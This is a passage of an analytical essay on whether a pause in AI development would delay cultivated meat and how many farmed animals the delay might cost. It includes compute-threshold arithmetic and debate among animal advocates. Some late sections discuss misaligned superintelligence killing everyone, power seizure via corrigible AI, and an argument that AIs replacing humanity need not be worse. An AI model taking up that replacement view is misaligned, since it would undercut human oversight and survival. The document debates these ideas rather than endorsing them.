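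Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for as long as the safety problem takes to solve, potentially decades. People could keep using existing models in the meantime, though perhaps with interruptions. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have 120 days to put them in monitored facilities, and would have to switch off any chips inspectors couldn't check. The treaty could also limit chip production, which might make AI services more expensive.

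The draft's allowance for existing models also depends on an August 2025 assumption that they could do little to help build superintelligence. AI companies now worry about models giving that help. A treaty signed today might therefore have to restrict how people use released models, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would require more invasive controls.

Some proposals are milder. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends audits above a compute threshold, with the power to halt development only if the risks prove unacceptable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would regulate when companies develop AI above a specified level of capability. Others are closer to MIRI's. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would ban human-level AI and lower its thresholds as algorithms improved.

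A pause in one country would probably be short. Scher and colleagues guess that the United States could pause alone for about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Food scientists in other countries, and perhaps in the United States, could then use that company's model.

### How a compute threshold works

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. For many language models, a good approximation is

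training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a small piece of the training data, such as part of a word or, in some biology models, one letter of DNA. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it.

Regulators can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and it has been a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. Heim and Koessler (2024) observe in *Training Compute Thresholds* that developers have reached higher capabilities through ever larger training runs. They advise regulators to update compute thresholds and use other measures alongside them.

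A fixed threshold becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 10²⁴ in two years. This is why they want to restrict research on algorithms too.

A fixed threshold also catches more models as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Above that level, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and places duties on its developer, but doesn't forbid training it. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to handle many models or keep raising the threshold. Biology models will probably grow too, so a model well below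 a limit today may have a successor above it.

### Where biology models fall

Two other well-known biology models took much more computing power to train than AlphaFold 3. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, can design new proteins, and Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute, was trained on the DNA of organisms across the tree of life.

EvolutionaryScale has published a figure for ESM3's training compute. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The figure for AlphaFold 3 is rougher, since it is based on the assumption that DeepMind used 256 chips for about twenty days at 30% of their maximum speed.

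| Model | Training compute | MIRI draft | PauseAI's ban | US reporting rule of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | About 4 × 10²² | Allowed with approval | Not covered | Below threshold |
| ESM3 | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden without an exception | Not covered | Above threshold |
| Evo 2 | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden without an exception | Not covered | Above threshold |

The US rule, part of an executive order by President Biden, required companies to tell the government about general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, because of concern that such models could help someone cause deliberate harm. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The rule never stopped anyone from training a model, but the same concern could make governments slower to exempt biology models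 from a pause than to exempt self-driving cars.

The MIRI draft applies only to new training, so researchers who have access to ESM3 and Evo 2 could keep using them. They could also adapt the models with a small amount of further training. ESM3 has 98 billion parameters, so by the same formula further training would reach 10²² operations after about 17 billion tokens, or more than 50 million proteins of typical length. A laboratory training it on results for a few thousand growth factors would fall far short of needing approval.

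Developers could no longer freely train a successor to Evo 2 of the same size or larger. Even for a smaller model, they might first have to get a new training method onto the approved list, which could matter because Evo 2 used an unusual type of neural network to handle very long stretches of DNA. For now this would be a small loss to cultivated meat, since Rethink Priorities found no company that reported using even AlphaFold.

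### Which research tools would survive

A pause would not affect most of the tools with measured results. Fitting a Gaussian process, the statistical model behind most Bayesian optimisation, to n results takes roughly n³/3 operations. The search for serum-free media at Davis ended with 180 experiments, so one fit would take about two million operations. A million fits would take 2 × 10¹² operations, and the MIRI draft's lowest threshold is five billion times higher. Models of a bioreactor, a microscope image or a panel of tasters generally need more computing, but still a tiny fraction of what a frontier model needs.

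Other tools depend on general models that companies have already released. Researchers use these models to read papers, write analysis code and draft applications to regulators. Ginkgo's automated laboratory, which uses GPT-5, is another example. Under a ban on new training, other laboratories could still copy this setup, give the model better instructions and connect it to better robots.

Companies also have models they have trained but not released. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three at Anthropic, from August, September and November 2026. The newest scores well above the company's best public model. A ban that covered only training would let Anthropic release it, so researchers could get better tools even after a pause began. PauseAI, however, would require approval before deployment.

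A long pause would prevent the development of the next several generations of general models. Some people hope these will work as autonomous research agents that could run a cultivated meat programme for months, choose which problems to work on, detect wrong measurements and direct robots in several laboratories. GPT-5 did not do this at Ginkgo, where people chose the task and improved the materials between rounds.

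Such agents would be hard to exempt for doing useful science, because an agent that can plan a long series of experiments on cells can probably plan one on AI models, which is the ability pause advocates fear most. Scher acknowledged in 2025 that inspectors would struggle to distinguish benign AI from dangerous AI. Only a literal reading of the *Statement*, with a limit just below superintelligence, would leave much room for these agents.

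### How much of the speed-up needs future models

In the earlier example of a 20-year research project, AI did 60% of the work ten times faster, which cut the project to about nine years. Suppose only future models can speed up that work tenfold, but existing AI can do it three times faster. Existing AI would then cut the project to 12 years, saving eight years. Future models would save another 2.8 years, which is 26% of the total saving.

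The share is larger if existing AI is less useful, or if future models also halve the time spent waiting for cells to grow, by making some experiments unnecessary:

| Speed-up of planning and analysis from existing AI | Share needing future models if waiting time is unchanged | Share needing future models if they halve waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 26% | 46% |
| 1.5 times | 63% | 73% |

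Nobody has measured these speed-ups for alternative proteins, so the table only shows how the answer depends on them. A reasonable guess is that a pause would forfeit about half of AI's benefit, as in the example near the start.

There are reasons for a lower estimate. Cultivated meat companies use much less AI than they could, so they have yet to gain most of the benefit of existing tools and could do so during a pause. Rethink Priorities' optimistic five-year forecast didn't depend on AGI, though it allowed for ordinary improvements in general models, some of which a pause would prevent. But if future models were good at predicting how cells behave in large vessels, they could save years of testing that existing AI can't.

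Some people hope that AI will go beyond research, with robots building bioreactors around the world or today's farm lobby becoming irrelevant. Existing models won't bring about either change. If ending factory farming depends on those changes, close to 100% of the benefit would come from AI that a strict pause would prevent for as long as it lasted.

### What AI companies have done so far

The slowdowns that AI companies have adopted are much smaller than anything pause advocates want. In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly, while promising that "Progress will still seem fast." In Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, he still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. But he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six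 weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.)

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group's response, Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. If the capabilities that would help cultivated meat arrive at about the same time as the dangerous ones, the delay will also set meat researchers back by a few days.

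Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait doesn't restrict food research and could delay it only indirectly, by making later models arrive later. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the wait absurdly short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extreme capabilities. Six waits would then total 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, and six of those would total 360 to 540 days. That is long enough to matter a little, if the waits add up and nothing else slows AI down.

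Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Food scientists are more likely to notice this measure, because outside researchers have to keep working with older models. Stricter filters might also block some legitimate questions about engineered microbes.

OpenAI has proposed limits that could slow progress more. The Next Web reported in November 2026, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests basing limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

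perplexity = e^L, where L is the average of −ln p

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If p is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as though the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum. It would apply only to models of text, so a company could still train a better model of protein sequences.

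General models could also keep improving under a limit on perplexity. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training where models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among freely downloadable models, those with the same perplexity have still improved about half as fast as the best. If the same held for the leading companies, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. A research agent that would otherwise be four years away might then take up to eight.

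凤凰网 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, has said the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many of them with far fewer. A pause that applied only above 10²⁶ would therefore have allowed most of those models and barely affected food researchers. A threshold low enough to stop them would have to be closer to the number of operations used to train the largest biology models. Evo 2 took about a forty-fifth of 10²⁶ operations, and the gap between general and biology models will shrink if general models keep getting more efficient and biology models keep growing. At some point no single threshold will stop the general models and spare the biology models, and an exemption will have to depend on inspectors judging what each model is for.

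## How many animals a delay would cost

A pause in AI would delay cheap cultivated meat by less than the length of the pause, because scientists would keep working in the meantime. Under the assumptions below, a two-year pause would delay the meat by about eleven months. In expectation, farmers would breed and kill between 8 and 43 billion more land animals because of the delay, depending on how likely the meat is to replace animal farming. Most of the inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows which of them matter.

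### From a pause to a delay

Let W be the remaining research, measured in years of work without AI. Research would run k times as fast with new AI as without any AI, and r times as fast with existing AI during a pause of d years.

Without a pause, the research takes W/k years. With one, scientists finish rd of the work during the pause, and the remaining W − rd takes (W − rd)/k years afterwards. The total is d + (W − rd)/k. Subtracting W/k leaves

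delay = d(1 − r/k)

This holds as long as the research is still unfinished when the pause ends.

In the earlier example, AI did 60% of the research ten times faster, which gives a k of 2.2. An r of 1.2 is roughly what existing AI would achieve if it did the same tasks only one and a half times faster. With these values, a twenty-year research programme would take 9.1 years without a pause. With a two-year pause, scientists would do 2.4 years' worth of work during the pause and need another 8 years for the remaining 17.6, so the programme would take 10 years in all, a delay of 0.9 years.

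W does not appear in the formula, so the delay is the same whether the product is ten years away or fifty. The delay is also the same if the new AI doesn't exist yet when the pause begins. If the pause moves its arrival from five years away to seven, research spends two extra years at the slower speed and the delay is again 0.9 years. The delay would be shorter if AI developers caught up afterwards, for example because chips had improved. It can't be longer than the pause, however fast the new AI makes research, unless the pause does lasting damage to the field.

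### From a delay to a number of animals

Imagine dividing today's animal farming into a hundred equal parts, some of which will close because of cultivated meat. A delay means that each of those parts closes 0.9 years later than it otherwise would, and goes on raising animals until then. The total cost is therefore

cost = delay × animals farmed per year × share finally displaced

A delay adds the same number of farmed animals whether the farms close all at once or over fifty years, provided that the number of animals farmed would otherwise stay constant and the delay doesn't change how many farms eventually close. Ord derives a more general version of this result, for the value of humanity's whole future, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Moving the curve of value over time earlier by a short period changes the total value by the length of that period multiplied by the difference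 between the curve's final and starting levels. A delay of the same length changes the total by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data, reports that people slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, most of them chickens. The total was 1.85% higher than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* gives 83 billion for 2022, a count that leaves out the male chicks killed by the egg industry. The estimates here use 85 billion, a round number between the two counts. Using the 2024 figure would raise every result by about 3%.

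If the final share is uncertain, its place in the formula goes to the chance of full displacement. Three figures from the debate about AGI give a range:

| Chance of full displacement | Where the figure comes from | Expected cost of a 0.9-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | McKay's illustration | About 8 billion land animals |
| 32% | Hazo's guess | About 25 billion |
| 56% | *Intergalactic Torture Chambers* | About 43 billion |

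This treats the three figures as equivalent, which makes the argument against a pause look stronger than it is, because a lot of farming could remain under Hazo's 32%.

An older post, *The extreme cost-effectiveness of cell-based meat R&D*, did the same multiplication to compare charities. It assumed 100 billion land animals a year and a one in ten chance of ending animal farming, so a year's delay would cost 10 billion animals. It also assumed that €100 million of funding brings the product one year closer. If so, the two-year pause would do about as much harm as taking €90 million away from the research. The fall in annual investment since 2022 has already taken away much more than that. (The comparison assumes that money reliably buys progress, which Believer Meats' bankruptcy gives some reason to doubt.)

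### Fish and crustaceans

Aquatic animals would make up almost all of the total if it included them. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* estimates 130 billion farmed fish in 2022, and Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed decapod crustaceans* estimates 630 billion farmed crustaceans, mostly shrimps and prawns. These estimates have wide ranges because governments report the animals by weight, so researchers have to divide by a typical weight for each species. Compassion in World Farming (2024) reports a peer-reviewed estimate that 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish are caught each year.

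| Animals | Killed per year | Cost of a 0.9-year delay, per percentage point of displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Land animals | 85 billion | 0.8 billion |
| Farmed fish | 86–180 billion | 0.8–1.6 billion |
| Farmed crustaceans | 310–950 billion | 2.8–8.6 billion |
| Wild-caught fish | 1,100–2,200 billion | 10–20 billion |

The table gives the number of animals per percentage point because the three guesses above are about meat in general, and cheap farmed shrimp may be much harder to replace than beef. But at the midpoint for crustaceans, a 2% chance of replacing farmed crustaceans would add 11 billion animals, more than an 11% chance of replacing all land animals. Wild-caught shrimp would add far more, since Faunalytics' *How Many Shrimps Are Killed For Food?* gives a range of 6.5 to 66 trillion a year.

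How much these numbers should count depends on how much shrimps and fish can suffer, which the formula can't measure. Lower demand also affects farmed and wild fish differently, because fewer farmed fish are bred, while wild fish that aren't caught live on and eventually die some other way.

### What changes the answer

The next table starts from the 25 billion land animals in the 32% case and changes one assumption at a time.

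| Assumption | Delay | Land animals |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 years | 25 billion |
| Existing AI does planning and analysis three times faster (r = 1.67) | 0.5 years | 13 billion |
| A full exemption for food research (r = k) | None | None |
| Factories, approvals or buyers set the pace | None | None |
| Progress stops until new AI arrives (r = 0) | 2 years | 54 billion |
| Farming grows by 1.85% a year for twenty years before displacement | 0.9 years | 36 billion |
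| A ten-year pause | 4.5 years | 124 billion |

A full exemption is unrealistic, because it would have to cover the general research agents that pause advocates most want to stop. But scientists could get much of the same benefit by using existing AI better, which needs no exemption under most proposals. Raising r from 1.2 to 1.67 nearly halves the delay's toll on animals.

The possibility that a stage other than research determines the timing matters more. If building factories and winning over buyers will take several years longer than the research, and can happen alongside it, an eleven-month research delay won't change when animal farming ends. An even chance of this would halve every estimate. At the other extreme, if animal farming will end only when robots can build bioreactors by the thousand, the pause may delay that end by its full length.

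Growth in farming increases the number of animals a delay would affect, because that number depends on how many are being farmed when cultivated meat replaces them. OECD's *Meat* projects that by 2035 the world will produce 12% more meat and eat 20% more poultry than in 2023–25. It attributes about a tenth of the growth in poultry production to heavier birds, so the number of birds would rise by about 18%. Growth of 1.85% a year for twenty years is therefore a fairly high but not absurd assumption.

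The effects of these changes multiply. Combining the higher r, an even chance that research sets the pace, and twenty years of growth reduces the 25 billion to about 10 billion. The same calculation applies to very small slowdowns. If Anthropic's recent delay to its next model postpones useful capabilities by two or three days, as the AI Futures Project forecasts for dangerous ones, the starting assumptions imply 70 to 100 million more land animals killed. Because farms kill more than 230 million land animals on an average day, a large number of animals doesn't by itself show that a delay is long or a policy unusual.

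### Errors that could reverse the sign

The starting case allows only two outcomes, in which AI either ends animal farming or leaves it at its present size. AI could also make it larger. Ord's result then implies

cost = delay × animals farmed per year × (1 − F)

where F is the expected final size of farming as a multiple of today's. If F is greater than 1, the cost is negative and a delay spares animals.

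Even a small chance that AI greatly expands farming can push F above 1. Suppose there is a 32% chance that AI ends farming, a 63% chance that it leaves farming as it is, and a 5% chance that it makes farming ten times larger, through cheaper meat, new farmed species or much higher incomes. Then F is 0.63 + 0.5, or 1.13, and a 0.9-year delay spares about 10 billion land animals. Someone could therefore be as hopeful about cultivated meat as Hazo and still think a pause would be good for animals, because of the 5% chance that farming grows tenfold.

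In a more ordinary version, AI makes conventional meat somewhat cheaper, so farming is larger by a proportion g wherever it survives. If p is the chance of full displacement, the two effects cancel out when g = p/(1 − p). At a p of 11%, farming would have to be 12% larger. At 32% it would have to be 47% larger, and at 56% more than twice as large. So the less likely cultivated meat is to succeed, the more easily cheaper chicken can reverse the conclusion.

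But that calculation assumes a pause would hold back both industries equally, which is doubtful. The OECD describes AI that slaughterhouses and processors can already use or are testing. One system found bone fragments in chicken breasts with 93% accuracy, and robots with cameras succeeded in 85% to 92% of trials at processing sheep. These are narrow tools, and farms and meat companies could keep installing them during a pause. Rethink Priorities also suspects, but cannot prove, that AI is worth more to cultivated meat, because conventional producers have fewer unsolved problems. It makes an exception for fish farming and for species that nobody can yet farm profitably. If a pause mainly holds back the alternatives, it spares few of the animals that cheaper meat would add.

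The post *Cultivating doubt* argues that cultivated meat will mostly take customers from other alternative proteins, which it considers better for animals and the environment, and that promoting it could do net harm. If so, delaying cultivated meat would harm few animals and might spare some. This would reverse the case against a pause only if AI did little for the other alternatives, but taste prediction and protein design should help plant-based and fermentation companies too.

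Finally, a pause might change how much farming eventually disappears, as well as when. A one-percentage-point change in the chance of ending farming changes the expected number of land animals farmed by 0.85 billion for every year that farming would have lasted, which adds up to the starting case's 25 billion over 29 years. A pause that raised the chance by one point would therefore offset the harm from the delay within 29 years of the date when farming would have ended, while a one-point drop would double the harm over the same period. Nobody can estimate the chance to within a point, so the delay could easily be the smaller of the two effects.

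### The parallel with medical cures

People make almost the same argument about medicine. If advanced AI will cure diseases, some people will die during a pause whom the cures would have saved. Bostrom (2026) gives the most developed version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and points out that 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI would eventually prevent all of those deaths, then by the formula, about 56 million more people would die because of a 0.9-year delay.

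Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. When he allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, waiting is often better, typically for a single-digit number of years. Many of his scenarios favour moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. So even this model doesn't rule out a two-year pause, though the timing matters. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

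The argument about animals is in one respect weaker than the medical one, because patients usually want a cure that works, while many people who could buy cultivated meat will prefer ordinary meat. It also needs a different moral view, because Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are alive now. If the same restriction were applied to animals, a pause would harm almost none of them, since most chickens raised for meat live for about six weeks and cultivated meat is years away.

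An advocate who counts the 25 billion has to care about animals that don't exist yet. But that also means caring about all the later animals and people whose lives depend on how the arrival of advanced AI goes. Bostrom notes that the risk of a permanent catastrophe becomes a central concern once future generations count. In 2003 he showed that, on such a view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes catastrophe less likely.

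The standard reply to both arguments is that the harm from a delay is limited. A two-year pause can add at most two years of farming, or 170 billion land animals at today's numbers. It would add that many only if cultivated meat were certain to end farming and all progress stopped during the pause. Unlike the harm from a permanent mistake, the harm from a delay also doesn't grow with the length of the future.

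Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) shows that bringing all progress forward by a year makes the future worse overall if it also brings humanity's end forward by a year, because people lose a year of life at today's quality. For farmed animals, losing that year is a benefit, since it is a year of factory farming. If a case for faster progress counts only farmed animals, then even human extinction would be a success by its measure, and few animal advocates would accept that as a guide to AI policy.

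The bounded-cost reply is less reassuring about a pause with no end date. In the twenty-year example, scientists using only existing AI would finish the research in 16.7 years instead of 9.1. Even a permanent pause would delay the research by only 7.6 years, at an expected cost of about 206 billion land animals given a 32% chance of displacement. But if that 32% chance depends on AGI, a permanent pause would eliminate it, and each year of continued farming would add 27 billion land animals to the expected cost.

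## Reasons for animal advocates to support a pause

Animal advocates who favour a pause do so mostly for reasons unrelated to meat. Advanced AI could determine how humans or machines treat animals for centuries, and these advocates think nobody is ready for that. If they are right about the stakes, a pause that improved the odds of a good outcome even very slightly would make up for the delay to cultivated meat. But a pause could also worsen the odds, and nobody has good evidence about which is more likely.

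### Michael Dickens and Holly Elmore

Dickens thinks that advocating a pause may be the best thing animal advocates can do, though he is not very confident. He summarized one argument in his reply to McKay. Animal advocates will probably have no power after AGI arrives, and will certainly have none after superintelligence does. It is also too hard to predict whether either would be good for animals, so humanity needs more time to work out how to make them good. Dickens calls this an argument from conservatism. He thinks a pause also has a high expected value, but finds that case harder to make.

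His longer piece, *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, argues that a pause would be a good idea even if alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, were solved. It lists dangers that would remain, such as AI-assisted coups, the mistreatment of sentient AIs and AI that disregards animals, and argues that a single unsolved problem could ruin the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are six such problems and humanity has an independent 80% chance of solving each one in time. The chance of solving all six is then 26%. Guaranteeing a solution to one problem would raise that to 33%, while a pause that increased the chance for each problem to 90% would raise the chance of solving all six to 53%.

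Dickens thinks the most compelling objection is that a global pause would be difficult to achieve, but he replies that solving all the problems in a short time would be even harder. He isn't confident that campaigning for a pause is the best choice, but he sees no clearly better option.

Elmore made the move in 2023. She has a background in animal advocacy and spent a decade in effective altruism, organising at Harvard and working at Rethink Priorities. She had heard the arguments about AI risk for years without working on them. She told The Inside View that the open letter calling for a pause and polls showing strong public support for regulating AI changed her mind. People in AI safety had assumed that the public would never understand the issue. She thought campaigning was the clear next step, and when others were less keen, she did it herself.

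Elmore writes in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that this forced her to quit her job and eventually to leave a community she loved. Her account is mainly about a political opening rather than a new discovery about animals, but animals are part of her reason for taking it. The Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore* quotes her as saying that "Existential safety is every person and every animal's safety", and that she feels a duty to protect sentient creatures.

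### Losing influence after AGI

Campaigns for animals work partly because companies need customers and politicians need votes. If AIs did most of the work and a few people controlled the AIs, companies and politicians would have little reason to listen. Dickens adds that AGI would be a better campaigner and policy expert than anyone in the movement, so the skills advocates have spent years building would lose their value. If he is right, a year of campaigning is worth more before AGI than after it, and a pause would give advocates more time before AGI.

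A short pause would not provide many. Jamie Harris, who wrote *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, notes that many campaigns to change companies' practices take three to five years to make a difference. A two-year pause would help advocates finish campaigns they had already started, but a new one might not pay off in time. (Harris has himself moved from farmed animal work to AI safety and related causes.)

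McKay's view that institutions could outlast AGI for a while is a more serious objection. If they do, advocates could keep campaigning with AI's help, and the years before AGI would be no more important than other years. But someone can favour a pause without being sure that McKay is wrong, because even a 30% chance of losing all influence would be a good reason to get as much done beforehand as possible. Harris thinks the long-run effects of ending factory farming before transformative AI arrives would matter far more than the suffering prevented in the next few years.

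### Not knowing whether advanced AI would be good for animals

Voters in the EA Forum's debate leaned towards disagreeing that if AGI goes well for humans, it will go well for animals. A commenter in *AGI & Animals* noticed that people clustered around mostly disagreeing and slightly agreeing, with a large gap at mostly agreeing. Tristan Katz, who put the chance of it going well for animals at 20%, wrote that the answer should depend on wild animals because most animals are wild. He called AGI "a terrible gamble" and said he would not take a bet with a 20% chance of winning everything and an 80% chance of losing everything.

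Dickens is more hopeful about AI that does what its makers intend. Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, estimates a 70% chance that an aligned superintelligence would be good for animals. He gets this by combining two cases:

- Researchers find a deep solution to alignment, such as giving AI the values people would hold if they knew more and thought longer. He gives this an 80% chance of being good for animals. It could happen if people deliberately stop building superintelligence or if progress is slow anyway, which together have a 30% chance.
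- Today's methods, or extensions of them, turn out to work. He gives this a 15% chance, and then an even chance of a good outcome for animals.

The average is (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50) / 0.45, or 70%. Dickens also gives a 40% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone, so he can expect aligned AI to help animals and still want a pause. He thinks the methods most likely to be good for animals are also the most likely to work, but that researchers put most of their effort into others.

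The extra time from a pause would be wasted if nobody used it to learn about animals. Dickens raises this problem himself in *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research*, where he says that most people don't care about wild animal welfare and that an aligned superintelligence might do better than humans. Jim Buhler, who writes about how to act under deep uncertainty, doubts that anyone's judgement about AI and animals is better than chance, because any estimate will leave out considerations that could reverse it and people have no reliable way of weighing the ones they know about. *On the desperate search for high-stakes action-guidance in TAIxAnimals* casts similar doubt on trying to make one AI future more likely because it looks better for animals.

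Researchers could still fill some of the gaps in knowledge during a pause. Compassion in Machine Learning, for example, creates training data meant to make AI models give more weight to animal welfare, and Sentient Futures wants tests that measure how much weight they give it. Researchers could use existing models to find out whether the effects of such training last. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled* claims that many people in AI safety have worked on animal welfare, and that they have thought more about superintelligence and animals than the animal movement has. If so, some of the people using the extra time would consider animals.

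### Locking in today's values

Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions become very hard to change for a long time. Elif Özdemir, another participant in the debate, compares AGI to the industrial revolution. She argues that trillions of farmed animals might have been spared extreme suffering if the industrial revolution had begun in a society that cared about animals. Today's values could also last if AI greatly extended human lives, because people who grew up eating meat would stay in charge instead of giving way to generations that grew up with alternatives.

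Dickens thinks an aligned superintelligence would create a dilemma. If its values are fixed, people have to get them right before building it. If it is corrigible, meaning it obeys its controllers and lets them change its goals, people could keep improving its values afterward. But the first people to control it could also use it to seize power, and the treatment of animals would then depend on what those people cared about.

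The constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude shows how hard it would be to get fixed values right. Unlike the company missions and principles that Bollard reviewed, it includes the welfare of animals and all sentient beings, but only as one of many values for Claude to weigh. Dickens guesses that an AI following the constitution would not ban factory farming against the wishes of the people it serves. He isn't sure anyone should want it to, because an AI that forces its own ethics on people could be catastrophic if its goals were even slightly wrong.

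One reader proposed a way out of the dilemma. An AI could refuse to help anyone seize power but allow changes to its values through a legitimate process with many participants. Society could then become kinder to animals and update the AI to match. Dickens answered that refusing to help with power grabs is itself a fixed value, and nobody knows how to build in that value and leave everything else open. (The reader wants a pause or a significant slowdown anyway.)

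If AI makes it cheap to act on kinder values, as Grunewald expects, today's values might be enough to end factory farming, even if they were locked in. This is less reassuring about wild animals, because many people value nature as it is. A society that took living ecosystems to other planets could multiply wild animal suffering without anyone intending to harm animals.

A pause would help only if people's values improved during it, or if developers found a better way to build values into AI. More than a century of growing concern for animals has coincided with an enormous increase in the number of farmed animals, so two more years would not obviously produce a kinder AI.

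### Extinction, and the reply that it would end farming

Dickens expects that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out all life on Earth. Animals, like humans, would then lose any chance of good lives in the future.

One reply is that the same catastrophe would end factory farming. Buhler pointed out in the debate that if nobody worked on AI safety, the expected result would be an AI that kills or disempowers humans, which would probably end farming too. If humans survive and later stop farming animals, advocates therefore can't credit AI safety with that outcome, because farming would also have ended without those humans. On this view, cultivated meat would repair part of the harm that human survival had allowed to continue.

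Most animal advocates don't accept that extinction would therefore be a good thing. Buhler discusses why the managers of an animal welfare fund don't try to reduce the number of meat eaters by making extinction more likely, and suggests that they and their donors care about other beings too, even though they chose to work on farmed animals. A guest interviewed by Sentientism said that if thinking about ethics leads someone to conclude they should murder everybody, "something went wrong".

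Another common answer is that survivors can correct their mistakes, while extinction is permanent. Buhler finds this weaker than it sounds because it assumes that future people would do more good than harm. Readers who care only about total suffering have to defend that assumption, but everyone else can oppose extinction on the ordinary belief that killing billions of people is wrong.

A world without humans would not necessarily be free of suffering, because an AI that replaced them might create sentient minds and treat them badly. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, gives a 52% chance that human-controlled AGI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AGI. *Thoughts on AI pause* (Vinding, 2024) quotes this estimate to show how little agreement there is that human control is better. Vinding considers it about equally urgent to avoid horrific futures run by AI and those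 run by people.

### Reasons not to buy time

By the earlier estimate, a pause would lead to 25 billion more land animals being farmed, or more if meat consumption keeps growing. This extra farming is more certain than most of the benefits of a pause, although it still depends on AI being able to end farming.

A pause could also hand the lead to less scrupulous developers, a claim made in the long debate that Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* set off. For animals, the danger is that a company that says nothing about their welfare would overtake one that at least mentions it. Pause advocates answer that they want a global agreement, which would hold everyone back. But a campaign for a global agreement could produce a weaker national pause instead.

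The time gained might also be less useful than it looks. One participant in that argument warned that progress may partly catch up after a temporary pause. Powerful AI would then arrive later, but the critical period just before it would be shorter. For this reason, among others, some people would rather develop human-level AI first and use its help during a later pause. Cultivated meat researchers would do better under that plan because they would have stronger AI to work with. But Elmore's objection to waiting for the ideal moment applies to this plan too, and the plan fails if human-level AI is already dangerous.

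Vinding adds that a pause could be desirable and still be the wrong cause to work on. He isn't opposed to campaigning for one, but he thinks most advocates are overconfident that it would help. He expects to reduce more suffering by working directly on the worst possible futures.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, makes an argument that should trouble anyone who rejects speciesism, the practice of giving some beings less moral weight because of their species. The usual case for delay rests on Bostrom's point that making a permanent catastrophe less likely can justify even a very long wait. Barnett thinks this reasoning works for an asteroid, which would leave no civilisation behind. But AIs that replaced humans could build their own civilisation, perhaps one full of sentient beings. He argues that unless there is evidence that their lives would be worth less, preferring a human future is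 just favouring one's own species.

Barnett says human extinction would be terrible for everyone alive at the time, but that they would also lose out if a delay kept medical advances from them. He suggests that accelerating AI is in the self-interest of people who put the risk of extinction below about 15%.

A reader objected that Barnett had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. Barnett replied that nobody has evidence for the opposite either, so people should suspend judgement. He accepts that an impartial case for delay is possible, for instance if the AIs would not be conscious or if misaligned AI would cause immense suffering, but he complains that people seldom provide evidence for such premises.

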